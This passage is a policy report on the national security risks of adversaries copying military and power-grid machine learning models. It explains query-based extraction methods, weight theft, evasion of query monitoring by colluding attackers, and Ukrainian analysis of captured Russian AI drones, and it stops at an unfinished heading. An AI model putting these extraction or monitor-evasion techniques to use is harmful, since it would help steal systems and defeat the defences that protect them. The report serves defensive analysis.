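# National security risks when an adversary extracts a nation's defence and infrastructure machine learning models

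## Background: the models at risk and what a copy is worth

Model extraction means obtaining a working copy of a machine learning model without its owner's consent. Companies worry about it because models are expensive to build. Armed forces and power grid operators have a further reason to worry, because an adversary with a copy can test it privately on almost any input, find the inputs it handles badly, and use them against the owner's system.

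A defender might fly drones over a contested border and use software to draw a box around anything in the video that looks like a military vehicle. An analyst then checks the boxes. If an adversary obtains a copy of the software, it can photograph its own trucks under nets, under cut branches, at dusk, or half inside a barn. It can then run every picture through the copy and keep the arrangements that produce no box. The defender cannot detect this testing because it happens on the adversary's own computers.

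The case is invented, but both sides of it have real counterparts. On the defender's side, the US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, has tested "aided target recognition" for drones with an operational unit. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the Army trains these models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so they can detect hidden or camouflaged ones. On the adversary's side, Lohn (2020) describes a small demonstration in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers. Lohn had an exact copy of a common image classifier, which labelled a photograph of a university building "castle" with 85.8 per cent confidence. After he made a series of changes that a person would hardly notice, the classifier labelled the same photograph "triceratops" with 99.9 per cent confidence. He likened his position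 to that of someone who recovers a crashed spy drone and uses it to design camouflage against the others. He could alter the digital photograph pixel by pixel, which nobody can do to a truck in a field, so the experiment supports the logic of the case more than its practicality.

### Models, copies and how close a copy is

In this report, a model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data and that turns an input (a video frame, tomorrow's weather) into a label, a forecast or a recommendation. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers. A model can have anywhere from a few weights to hundreds of billions. During training, a program feeds the model examples, compares each output with the right answer, adjusts the weights a little to shrink the difference, and repeats. The examples can be hard to obtain. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine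 conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine.

An adversary with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs, called queries, and see its answers. An adversary with white-box access knows the model's weights and its architecture, which is the plan by which the weights combine, and can run the model on its own computers as often as it likes. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines "white-box" more strictly in its taxonomy of attacks, to include knowledge of the training data, so a thief who has only the weights and architecture is a "gray-box" attacker. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data, uses "extraction" only for copying a model through queries and treats the theft of a model file as something else. A wider meaning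 that covers both is more useful for defence, because the defender has much the same problem however the adversary got the model.

A copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often its output is correct, or by its fidelity, which is how often its output matches the original's, mistakes included. The difference is central to this subject because a copy can be as accurate as the original without sharing its blind spots. Suppose the drone model classifies 1,000 pictures as "vehicle" or "no vehicle" and gets 100 of them wrong. One copy also gets 100 wrong, but a different 100. Both are 90 per cent accurate, yet they disagree on 200 pictures, so the copy's fidelity is 80 per cent. An adversary can't use this copy to find the trucks that the defender will miss, because it gets all of those pictures right. A second copy gets the same 100 pictures wrong as the original. Its accuracy is also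 90 per cent, but its fidelity is 100 per cent, and the adversary can use it to find every blind spot in that set.

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) ties the choice between accuracy and fidelity to the attacker's motive. Someone who steals a model to avoid paying for it wants accuracy, so a copy that corrects the original's errors would suit them. It would not suit someone on reconnaissance, who wants fidelity. (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses "extraction accuracy" for the copy's success at mimicking the original, which is close to fidelity.) A high fidelity score on ordinary test data may not hold in war, which produces many inputs unlike those data. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit the explanations some models give with their answers, points out that a copy of a decision tree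 can agree with the original on ordinary test data and still lack branches that those data never reach.

### Where such models are in use

Classification models sort inputs into categories. The best-known military example is Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme for labelling drone imagery. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is a command platform from the software company Palantir. According to the Reuters text in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), it automatically identifies potential targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles in data from satellites, drones and radars. Intrusion detection is also classification, applied to network traffic. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says that military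 units and infrastructure operators increasingly rely on models in cyber defence, grid management and tactical surveillance.

Other models forecast a quantity. Electricity demand is a clear civilian example, because supply has to match it from minute to minute. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes how operators use forecasts of demand minutes to hours ahead to balance the system, and forecasts up to days ahead to schedule reserves. Zheng's presentation for the operator of New England's grid, *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, calls such forecasting the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations. AEMO's *AI in Power Systems* reports that six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States shared their experiences in September 2024, and that most were exploring machine learning for forecasting and for setting reserves.

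Decision-support systems go one step further and recommend an action to a person who decides. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that Maven also does this, with an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" that proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. Civilian language is more tentative. The Texas grid operator, in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), writes that such systems "can assist" its control-room staff with real-time recommendations, which describes potential as much as practice. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance on AI in the equipment that runs physical processes. The agencies warn of models that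 drift away from the process they describe and of systems that bypass safety procedures.

Military use is growing quickly. A Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Coast Guard now wants the system too (Harper, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, November 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief has described its spread into logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

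Maven is a platform that contains several models, including a vehicle detector and a weapons recommender. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), operators question its data through a commercial language model. An adversary that copies the vehicle detector does not also get the other two models, so saying that it stole "the system" is nearly always too imprecise.

### What a copy is worth

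An adversary can use a copy to predict the advice the defender will get from its software, without tampering with the software or its inputs. If the adversary knows roughly what the defender's sensors will pick up tomorrow, it can run similar data through the copy tonight and see which vehicles the software will flag or which response it will recommend.

An adversary with a copy of a model can also mislead the defender by finding an input that produces the wrong output and then arranging for that input to occur. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up across the Channel from Calais in 1944 so that German reconnaissance would expect the invasion there. A copy of a recognition model lets an adversary test its decoys repeatedly before using them, which the Allies could not do with Luftwaffe photo-interpreters.

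An adversary can also use a copied model to learn about its training data. NIST describes techniques for working out whether a particular record was in the training data, or what share of the data had some property, and cites research that rebuilt training examples of some classifiers from their weights. With a military recognition model, the adversary might learn which of its own sites and vehicle types the defender had managed to photograph. This extrapolates from research on civilian data, but the stakes are clear when the training data are classified.

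Finally, the adversary gains the model's capability without the cost of building it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that a thief can also retrain a stolen model for its own purposes. This gain is limited for the drone model, because the defender built it to find the adversary's trucks, and the adversary already knows where those are. To get a useful detector, the adversary would need pictures of the defender's vehicles to retrain the copy on. It could more easily reuse a good intrusion detector or demand forecaster.

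The harm from ordinary intellectual property theft is almost entirely of that last kind, with some of the third. If a competitor steals a translation model, the owner loses sales, but the model translates as well as it did before. Prediction and deception, by contrast, damage the original. A recognition model is used against people who are trying not to be recognised, and its value depends on their not knowing where it fails. Once they know, the model is less useful to the defender, even though its weights are unchanged. In a military context, Schwarzer and colleagues call an extracted model an "operational testbed" because the adversary can develop and check its evasion strategies without any interaction that the defender could observe. NIST likewise describes extraction as often "a step toward other attacks".

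The distinction depends on whether someone hostile can influence the model's inputs, so it does not exactly match the division between military and civilian models. A bank's fraud detector also faces opponents who choose their inputs, and its theft would hurt the bank in the same way. A military model that forecasts engine wear faces no such opponent unless the adversary can tamper with the sensor readings.

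Some writers treat the danger as already proven. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, argues that the Russian military hackers known as Sandworm have shown how it can be done. By his account, they spent months learning the logic of the control systems in Ukrainian substations, and in October 2022 used the grid's own management software to trip its circuit breakers during a missile strike. The attack is a good analogy for patience and timing, but it involved control software, and nobody in his account copied a model that had learned from data or worked out where it makes mistakes. Evidence is needed that the same approach would work against such a model.

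### Five conditions for harm in wartime

For a stolen model to change the course of an engagement, several things have to go right for the adversary.

1. **The adversary obtains a copy.** It may train a substitute model on the answers to its queries, steal the weights, or capture equipment that carries them. Comiter expected the loss of such equipment to be routine in future wars, because battlefield bandwidth is scarce and models therefore have to run on the devices in the field.

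2. **The copy is faithful and current.** Jagielski and Papernot describe an experiment in which researchers ran the same training procedure twice and got two models that did not behave identically, owing to randomness in the process. A defender that retrains its model therefore probably moves some of the mistakes on which the adversary is counting. Probably not all of them: Lohn notes that a doctored picture can fool many different classifiers at once, although forcing a specific wrong answer is harder without the right model.

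3. **The adversary knows the inputs or can influence them.** It has a great deal of control over how its own trucks look. It has none over the weather that drives a demand forecast, although it can read the same weather report as the grid operator. Knowledge is enough for prediction, while deception needs influence.

4. **The effect survives real conditions.** A net that hides a truck from the copy in a clear photograph also has to work in dust, from another angle, at a distance and through a different camera. A radar or an infrared sensor on the same drone may give the truck away regardless.

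5. **The defender acts on the output.** Lohn's illustration is a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign and stops anyway, because its laser has detected crossing traffic. People can play the part of the laser, and Palantir maintains that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The time they have for it is shrinking, though. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026 an American officer told CBS News of a decision that "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier and now took three minutes, with a human approving the target. In the Iran campaign, by the Pentagon's figures, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure does not reveal how many of those targets the software proposed, or how long anyone looked at them.

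Only deception needs all five conditions. Prediction doesn't require any influence over the inputs, and the loss of secrets or of the capability requires little beyond the copy itself, so those harms can arise in peacetime. The five conditions are not independent, because an intelligence service that can take the weights from a protected network can probably also find out which cameras feed the model, how often the defender retrains it and how closely the analysts check its boxes. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities, which gives about 3 per cent if each is as likely as not, would therefore probably understate the chance that all five hold.

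## Copying a model by asking it questions

An adversary that can only send queries to a model can still copy it, because every answer carries some information about the weights. The adversary sends the model inputs, records its answers, and trains a substitute model on the pairs as if a human labeller had supplied the answers. As Jagielski and Papernot note, this spares the adversary the labelling, which is usually an expensive part of building a model. To test the substitute, the adversary keeps some pairs out of the training and counts how often the substitute gives the same answer as the original on them. When done with permission, the same procedure is ordinary distillation, which companies use to make small models out of large ones.

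### Three answers that give away a whole model

For the simplest models the adversary doesn't need to train anything. It can solve for the weights with school algebra.

As a hypothetical example, an intrusion detector might use two features of a network connection, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the amount of data leaving the network (*x*₁) and the age of the user's account (*x*₂). The detector is a logistic classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant called the bias to get a score, *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It converts the score into a probability of attack, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The adversary can reverse this conversion by calculating the log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each probability the detector returns gives the adversary one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias.

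| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | *b* + *w*₁ = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *b* + *w*₂ = −0.5 |

The bias is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1. The adversary now has the entire model. It can calculate, without sending another query, that the detector would give the input (1, 1) a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.818. It also knows that the detector gives older accounts lower scores, and exactly how much extra data an old account can send before the probability passes one half.

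A logistic classifier with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to copy it, however much data it was trained on. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) on models they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also copied models held in their own accounts on commercial services. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries, 70 seconds and about seven cents. On BigML, they used a different method to copy a decision tree for credit risk in 1,150 queries.

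These old results on small models still matter for defence because small models are still used. Logistic classifiers and decision trees are fast and easy to inspect, so they are natural choices for sorting network traffic.

### When the model returns only a label

If the detector reports only "attack" or "no attack", the same three queries return "attack", "attack" and "no attack", and many models fit those answers. One of them has a bias of 1 and weights of 1 and −3. It gives the input (1, 1) a score of −1 and labels it "no attack", while the real detector labels it "attack".

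To narrow the possibilities, the adversary has to find where the label changes. In the example, it changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (0, 1). The adversary can locate the change to within a thousandth in ten queries by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining gap, but then has to do the same in other directions. Even then, labels never reveal the scale of the weights, because doubling all of them leaves every label unchanged. An adversary that only wants to know what sets off the alarm does not need the scale.

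For classifiers with two classes, Tramèr's team needed about 2,050 label-only queries on average, some 50 times as many as with probabilities. For classifiers with more than two classes, they needed about 100 times as many. Copying small neural networks with 20 hidden units took 108,200 label-only queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on 99.2 per cent of test inputs. With probabilities, about 5,400 queries were enough for over 99.9 per cent agreement. Hiding the probabilities makes copying slower and the copies slightly less exact, but a patient adversary can still copy the model.

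### Why deep networks are harder to copy exactly

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a simple rule to them, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The ReLU creates kinks in the network's output, where the slope changes suddenly. For example, if a single unit computes 2*x* − 1, applies the ReLU and has its result multiplied by 3, the output stays at zero until *x* reaches 0.5 and then climbs by 6 for each unit of *x*. An adversary who finds the kink and measures the slope knows how the unit behaves. The adversary can't tell whether the slope of 6 comes from 2 × 3 or 1 × 6, but both versions give the same output for every input, so either one works as a copy.

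Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a working attack on networks with two layers of weights. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their copies of networks with up to 50,000 weights agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 weights, the copies differed on two images. The attack needed many queries, roughly 150,000 for the smallest network and 1.2 million for the largest. It also assumed that the model returned its raw scores to full computer precision, which an operator has no good reason to allow.

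Depth makes a network harder to copy. A kink may come from any layer, and the adversary cannot easily tell which. The adversary controls the inputs to the first layer directly, but controls the inputs to later layers only through the layers before them. Small measurement errors also grow from one layer to the next. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) cites a result that, for a broad family of learning methods, random networks become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper. Trained networks aren't random, so the result suggests that deep ones may be hard to extract but doesn't guarantee it. Later work extended the kink method to somewhat deeper networks.

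Language models are even harder to copy because they are far larger and take in words, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount to see how the output shifts. Even so, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered one layer of commercial models by working backwards from their outputs.

A language model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, as a candidate for what comes next. Its last layer computes these scores from a much shorter internal list of numbers. If the list has 2,048 entries, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Once an attacker has collected the scores for 2,048 different prompts, the scores for any further prompt are therefore a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The attacker can work out the length of the list by finding the point at which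 this starts, and can use the same algebra to recover the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. Their hidden dimensions (the length of the list of numbers passed to the last layer) are 1,024 and 2,048. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension and estimated that recovering the layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work, and OpenAI and Google both changed their services afterwards. An adversary could not run a model from its last layer alone, so the result matters mainly because it showed that ordinary paid access could leak some of a model's exact weights.

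Two years later, the exact method still did not reach past the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines the next layer down and argues that the nature of the model's answers blocks the attack there, so a cleverer method should not be expected to succeed. If that is right, an adversary that wants the exact weights of a large model will have to steal the file, though it can still use queries to train an approximate copy.

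### How faithful a trained copy is

Approximate copying does work on large models. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 193 million weights, which its owners had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They sent it about 1.3 million public images and trained a substitute on the outputs. The substitute had the correct category among its top five guesses 94.3 per cent of the time, against 97.2 per cent for the original. Its fidelity, or agreement with the original, was 96.2 per cent by a similar top-five measure.

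The team also trained a comparison model on the public labels of the same images, without querying the original. Its fidelity was 95.1 per cent, so over a million queries had added only about one percentage point. Most of the resemblance arose because both models had learned to recognise the same things. For a defender, this means that the queries gave away less than the headline figure suggests, but also that an adversary with good images of its own can get a fairly similar model without any access to the original.

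An adversary that already has suitable images also needs fewer queries. In an experiment with thumbnail images in ten categories, the adversary had many unlabelled images and asked the model to label only 250 of them. The copy agreed with the original on 88.8 per cent of test images. With 4,000 labels, agreement rose to 94 per cent. The unlabelled images were the original model's own training set, which gave the adversary an advantage. But an army copying a model that recognises its trucks would have plenty of relevant photographs.

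How useful 94 per cent agreement is to someone looking for blind spots depends on how many errors the two models share. Two yes-or-no classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If each errs on 10 per cent of inputs, and both err on a share *s* of all inputs, they disagree on 20 per cent − 2*s*. The two drone classifiers in the previous section were each 90 per cent accurate and shared no errors, so they agreed on only 80 per cent of pictures, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy. If their errors had been independent, *s* would be 1 per cent and they would agree on 82 per cent.

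The repeated-training experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which chance alone made the copies differ, shows where real copies fall. Jagielski's team gave an imaginary adversary everything short of the weights, including the original's training data and settings, and had it train copies of a clothing classifier that was about 90 per cent accurate. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4 per cent of test images. Put into the formula for a yes-or-no classifier, 93.4 per cent agreement means that *s* is 6.7 per cent. So if the adversary used the copy to pick 100 pictures that ought to fool the original, about 67 would do so. (The clothing classifier had ten categories, so this is only a rough translation.)

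A commander hiding 100 trucks might be satisfied if 67 stayed hidden, but one hiding a single missile launcher would want better odds. Fidelity matters most to the second kind of adversary.

The 93.4 per cent figure also applies only to ordinary test images. Agreement between the copies fell to 67.1 per cent on images the researchers had altered to mislead the original model, and to 60.2 per cent on random noise. Agreement on an image of a truck under a net would probably fall between the figures for ordinary images and random noise.

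Most of the more recent evidence on trained copies comes through reviews. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* cites work that reproduced performance like that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, with few resources, and other work that reconstructed the object detectors and path planners of self-driving cars from queries alone. The object detectors are the closest civilian relatives of the drone model. Schwarzer and colleagues point to attacks that generate artificial inputs, so the attacker needs no similar data to start with. Government guidance now treats model extraction as an established type of attack. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), lists it first among eleven known attacks. None of these sources measures how faithfully anyone can copy a fielded military model, and the survey says that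 theory cannot yet quantify how extractable a given model is.

### Who can put questions to a defence model

Any paying customer could query the commercial services in these experiments, but a recognition model on a military network isn't open in this way, so the adversary first has to find a way to send it queries.

Insiders have the easiest access. Some of the many users of a platform like Maven probably see a model's full output, including confidence scores. But submitting pictures by hand is slow. At 100 a day, the 4,000 labels of the thumbnail experiment would take 40 days, and the 1.2 million queries of the exact attack would take 33 years. An insider who can record a video feed, together with the boxes that the software draws on it, can collect data much faster. At 30 frames a second, one hour of video contains 108,000 inputs with their outputs, and recording it requires no suspicious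 queries. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an hour of video is far less useful than 108,000 separate pictures, but a feed may run for months.

Allies and contractors often have similar access. Schwarzer and colleagues expect military software to move towards federated networks, in which many different clients share the same services. An adversary that breaks into even a loyal ally's account can ask the model whatever that ally can. Contractors that test or integrate a model run it in bulk as part of the job, so heavy use by them looks normal.

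If the defender uses a product that is also sold to others, such as an intrusion detector, an adversary could buy it through a front company and query it on its own premises. What the adversary learns will apply to the defender's copy only to the extent that both run the same version with the same settings.

An enemy without an account can still watch how the defender reacts. This can work well against an intrusion detector, since anyone on the internet can send traffic to a public-facing network and see whether the connection stays open. The attacker learns only a label, with no probability, so copying the model takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues name the evasion of intrusion detectors as a case where the stakes could justify those extra queries.

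Copying a recognition model this way is much harder. The adversary parks a truck under a net and waits to see whether a drone turns towards it or artillery opens fire. If nothing happens, the software may have missed the truck, an analyst may have dismissed the detection, or the defender may have saved its shells for other targets. Suppose the visible reaction matches the software's output three times out of four. To be about 95 per cent sure of one label, the adversary would have to repeat the same arrangement nine times and take the majority result. Collecting 250 labels would take 2,250 exposures, and the adversary would lose the truck in some of them. Field observation on this scale might confirm a few suspicions about the model or test a copy the adversary already has, but it is a poor way to build a copy.

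### What the defender can do about queries, and what it costs

The easiest defence is to return less information in each answer. If the small intrusion detector rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, it would return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the adversary would calculate weights of about 1.8 and −0.8 instead of 2 and −1. The copy would be less accurate but still usable. In Tramèr's experiments, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on multi-class logistic models. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did much better than one that used only labels.

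Limits on a model's output work best against attacks that recover its weights exactly. Jagielski and colleagues say that any of the usual limits would break their own attack of this kind. The same limits barely affect copies trained on the model's answers. When the big image classifier revealed only its top five probabilities instead of all 1,000, the fidelity of the best copy fell from 96.2 to 95.9 per cent. Limits also remove information that the defender's own staff use. For example, an analyst with 200 boxes to check wants to know which ones the software was unsure about.

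A defender can also add noise, deliberately making some answers wrong. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, measured the effect on honest users and on the adversary's copy in a small artificial example. With one kind of noise, honest users got the true label 86 per cent of the time, while the copy matched the true model 92 per cent of the time. The copy was more accurate than the service's answers because the errors fell evenly on both sides of the boundary and largely cancelled out in training. With lopsided noise, users got the true label 98 per cent of the time and the copy matched the true model 90 per cent of the time. This result is much better for the defender, but the adversary also chose less informative queries in that case, so the improvement is not all due to the noise.

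The same paper also shows in theory that if the defender randomises the labels in some region of inputs, then under its assumptions honest users lose as much as the adversary does. To hold a copy to 90 per cent agreement, the defender has to give its own side wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. Noise can hurt the adversary more than honest users while the adversary has few queries. In an earlier experiment that Xian and colleagues discuss, the defender flipped labels close to the boundary with a probability of 0.48. After 1,000 queries the copy was right about 62 per cent of the time, while honest users got right answers about 90 per cent of the time. But inputs close to the boundary are the hard ones. For the drone model these are the pictures of half-hidden trucks, which the Army wanted the software for, and the analyst would get answers little better than chance on them.

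Techniques that protect the privacy of training data do not stop an adversary from copying the model. Tramèr's team give the example of a classifier whose weights are all set to zero, whatever the training data. It reveals nothing about anyone's records, but an adversary can still copy it perfectly with a handful of queries.

Watermarking gives a model's owner a way to find evidence of copying. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. Jagielski and Papernot compare it to the digital rights management used for music and films. A company can take such evidence to court, but an army can't sue its enemy and will rarely get to query a copy that the enemy keeps on its own computers. A watermark might help to identify a copy inside captured equipment, but by then the adversary will already have been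 able to use it.

Monitoring looks more promising for defence models than for a public service, because a military operator knows who its users are and roughly how many queries their work requires. It can cap the number of queries and investigate anyone who exceeds the cap. More refined systems check whether a user's queries resemble ordinary work. They are weakest against insiders, whose queries are part of their ordinary work. They also tend to assess each user separately. In a laboratory simulation, Schwarzer and colleagues found that a well-known detector of this kind could recognise a single attacker but failed against several working together.

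A defender could make the detector more sensitive, but according to the same paper, the resulting false alarms would shut out legitimate users. Caps have a similar drawback, because a limit that nobody notices in peacetime will restrict analysts on the first day of a war, when they are all running far more pictures than usual. The operator will then be under pressure to lift it.

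## Stolen weights and captured equipment

An adversary that steals the weights has an exact copy of the model. In the previous section, even with a copy trained on the original's own data, only about 67 of every 100 deceptions the adversary picked would have worked. With the actual weights, all 100 should work, as long as the pictures reach the defender's model in the same form. The thief also sends no queries to the original, so query caps and monitoring cannot catch it. The theft is harder to notice than the theft of a tank, because the owner still has the original file.

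The thief also needs the architecture, but that is rarely much of an obstacle. RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the architecture contains little information, many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal weights. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real systems of some kind. Only two of the 38 involve copying a model through its answers. The others range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and "military takeover". Some are cheap. The researchers mention a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

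With the experts' help, the researchers estimated how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-resourced state operations. Eight methods looked feasible only for the top two classes. The researchers then described five security levels, each of which should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
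|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A restricted software interface to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
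| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At SL5, weights not in production use sit on a network with no outside connection, and the rules prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Software and hardware come from the organisation itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations.

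There is little sign that the top level has since become easy to reach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied the same scheme to the methods and know-how behind AI systems. It identified 44 attack vectors and warned that protection against highly capable states might require government support and years of preparation. The warning applies only partly to weights, because know-how is carried in people's heads and is harder to secure than a file.

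RAND's scheme also gives a rough idea of how much protection existing US government standards offer. Its SL3 benchmark includes NIST SP 800-171, a standard for sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems, and the "Expert" level of CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. SL4 adds the "High" standard of FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. RAND asks for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented intelligence only at SL5. A contractor with the "Expert" certificate would have met one part of a benchmark designed to protect against criminals and insiders, so the certificate alone would be poor evidence that the contractor's weights were safe from a foreign intelligence service.

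### Applying the levels to contractors and utilities

RAND wrote for companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, and assumed that the weights of such models fill terabytes. Size helps the defender because a large transfer is slow and conspicuous. If a hardware limit allowed only one megabyte per second to leave the network, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy out a one-terabyte model, and the security team might notice in that time. A drone's vision model might have five million weights, which take up 10 megabytes at two bytes each, so copying it out at the same rate would take ten seconds.

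RAND also advises organisations to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. An army cannot do this if it installs a model on 10,000 drones, because each drone carries a copy of the weights towards the enemy.

In other respects, a defence organisation can protect its models more easily. A frontier company has to keep its models online for customers, while a model that serves analysts on a classified network can stay there. RAND's feasibility estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, so they probably overstate an attacker's chances against a well-run classified site. Even if a contractor protects a model well at the training site, an adversary might still obtain it from a test range or a crashed aircraft.

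Utilities lack classified networks and the budgets of frontier AI companies. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that multiple foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. It infers that the sector's security requirements and resources are not enough to keep foreign states out consistently. A utility is unlikely to build eight layers of security around a model that forecasts demand, so an intruder already inside its network could copy the model along with everything else.

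### AI-equipped weapons captured in Ukraine

A weapon that has to work without a radio link carries its model on board. Bondar (2026), writing for the think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted V2U drones, a Russian type that appears to choose its own targets. The drones had no components for operator control but enough computing power to run perception and decision software.

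Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U drone and found that most of its components came from China, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* identifies the drone's computer as a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for robotics. Investigators have now linked the module to four families of Russian weapons. One is the S-71M cruise missile, but its use of AI is inferred from the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*.

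A drone that hits its target usually destroys its own computer, so captors learn most from drones that fail. Electronic jamming in the Kherson region brought down a Russian drone with automatic guidance for the last stage of its flight. Ukrainian troops captured it partly because it had not yet reached its target and locked on, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*.

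The most informative case so far is a Russian drone attack that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tom's Hardware summarises what The New York Times learned about it from Ukrainian officials and forensic specialists. The modules from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that listed the kinds of object it would attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* gives the same account and adds that the system had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency showed Times reporters two guidance systems with damaged but recognisable Jetson parts.

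A list of target types is useful even without the weights, because the other side can use it to decide what to disguise. Zaporizhzhia's defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. With a working copy of the Russian model, Ukrainian engineers could test in a lab which angles work. None of these accounts mentions anyone doing this, or Ukraine copying and running the weights.

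The case is therefore close to, but not quite, a publicly confirmed theft of a fielded military model. Ukrainian investigators read data belonging to the model from a weapon used in combat. They could probably have read the weights just as easily, because the drone needed them to recognise anything and the module was unencrypted. It is not publicly known whether Ukraine has a working copy.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Leaks like these come to light when the files circulate online, but an intelligence service would have no reason to post files it had stolen. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The small number of known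 thefts is therefore weak evidence about how many have happened.

### Recovering a model from a running chip

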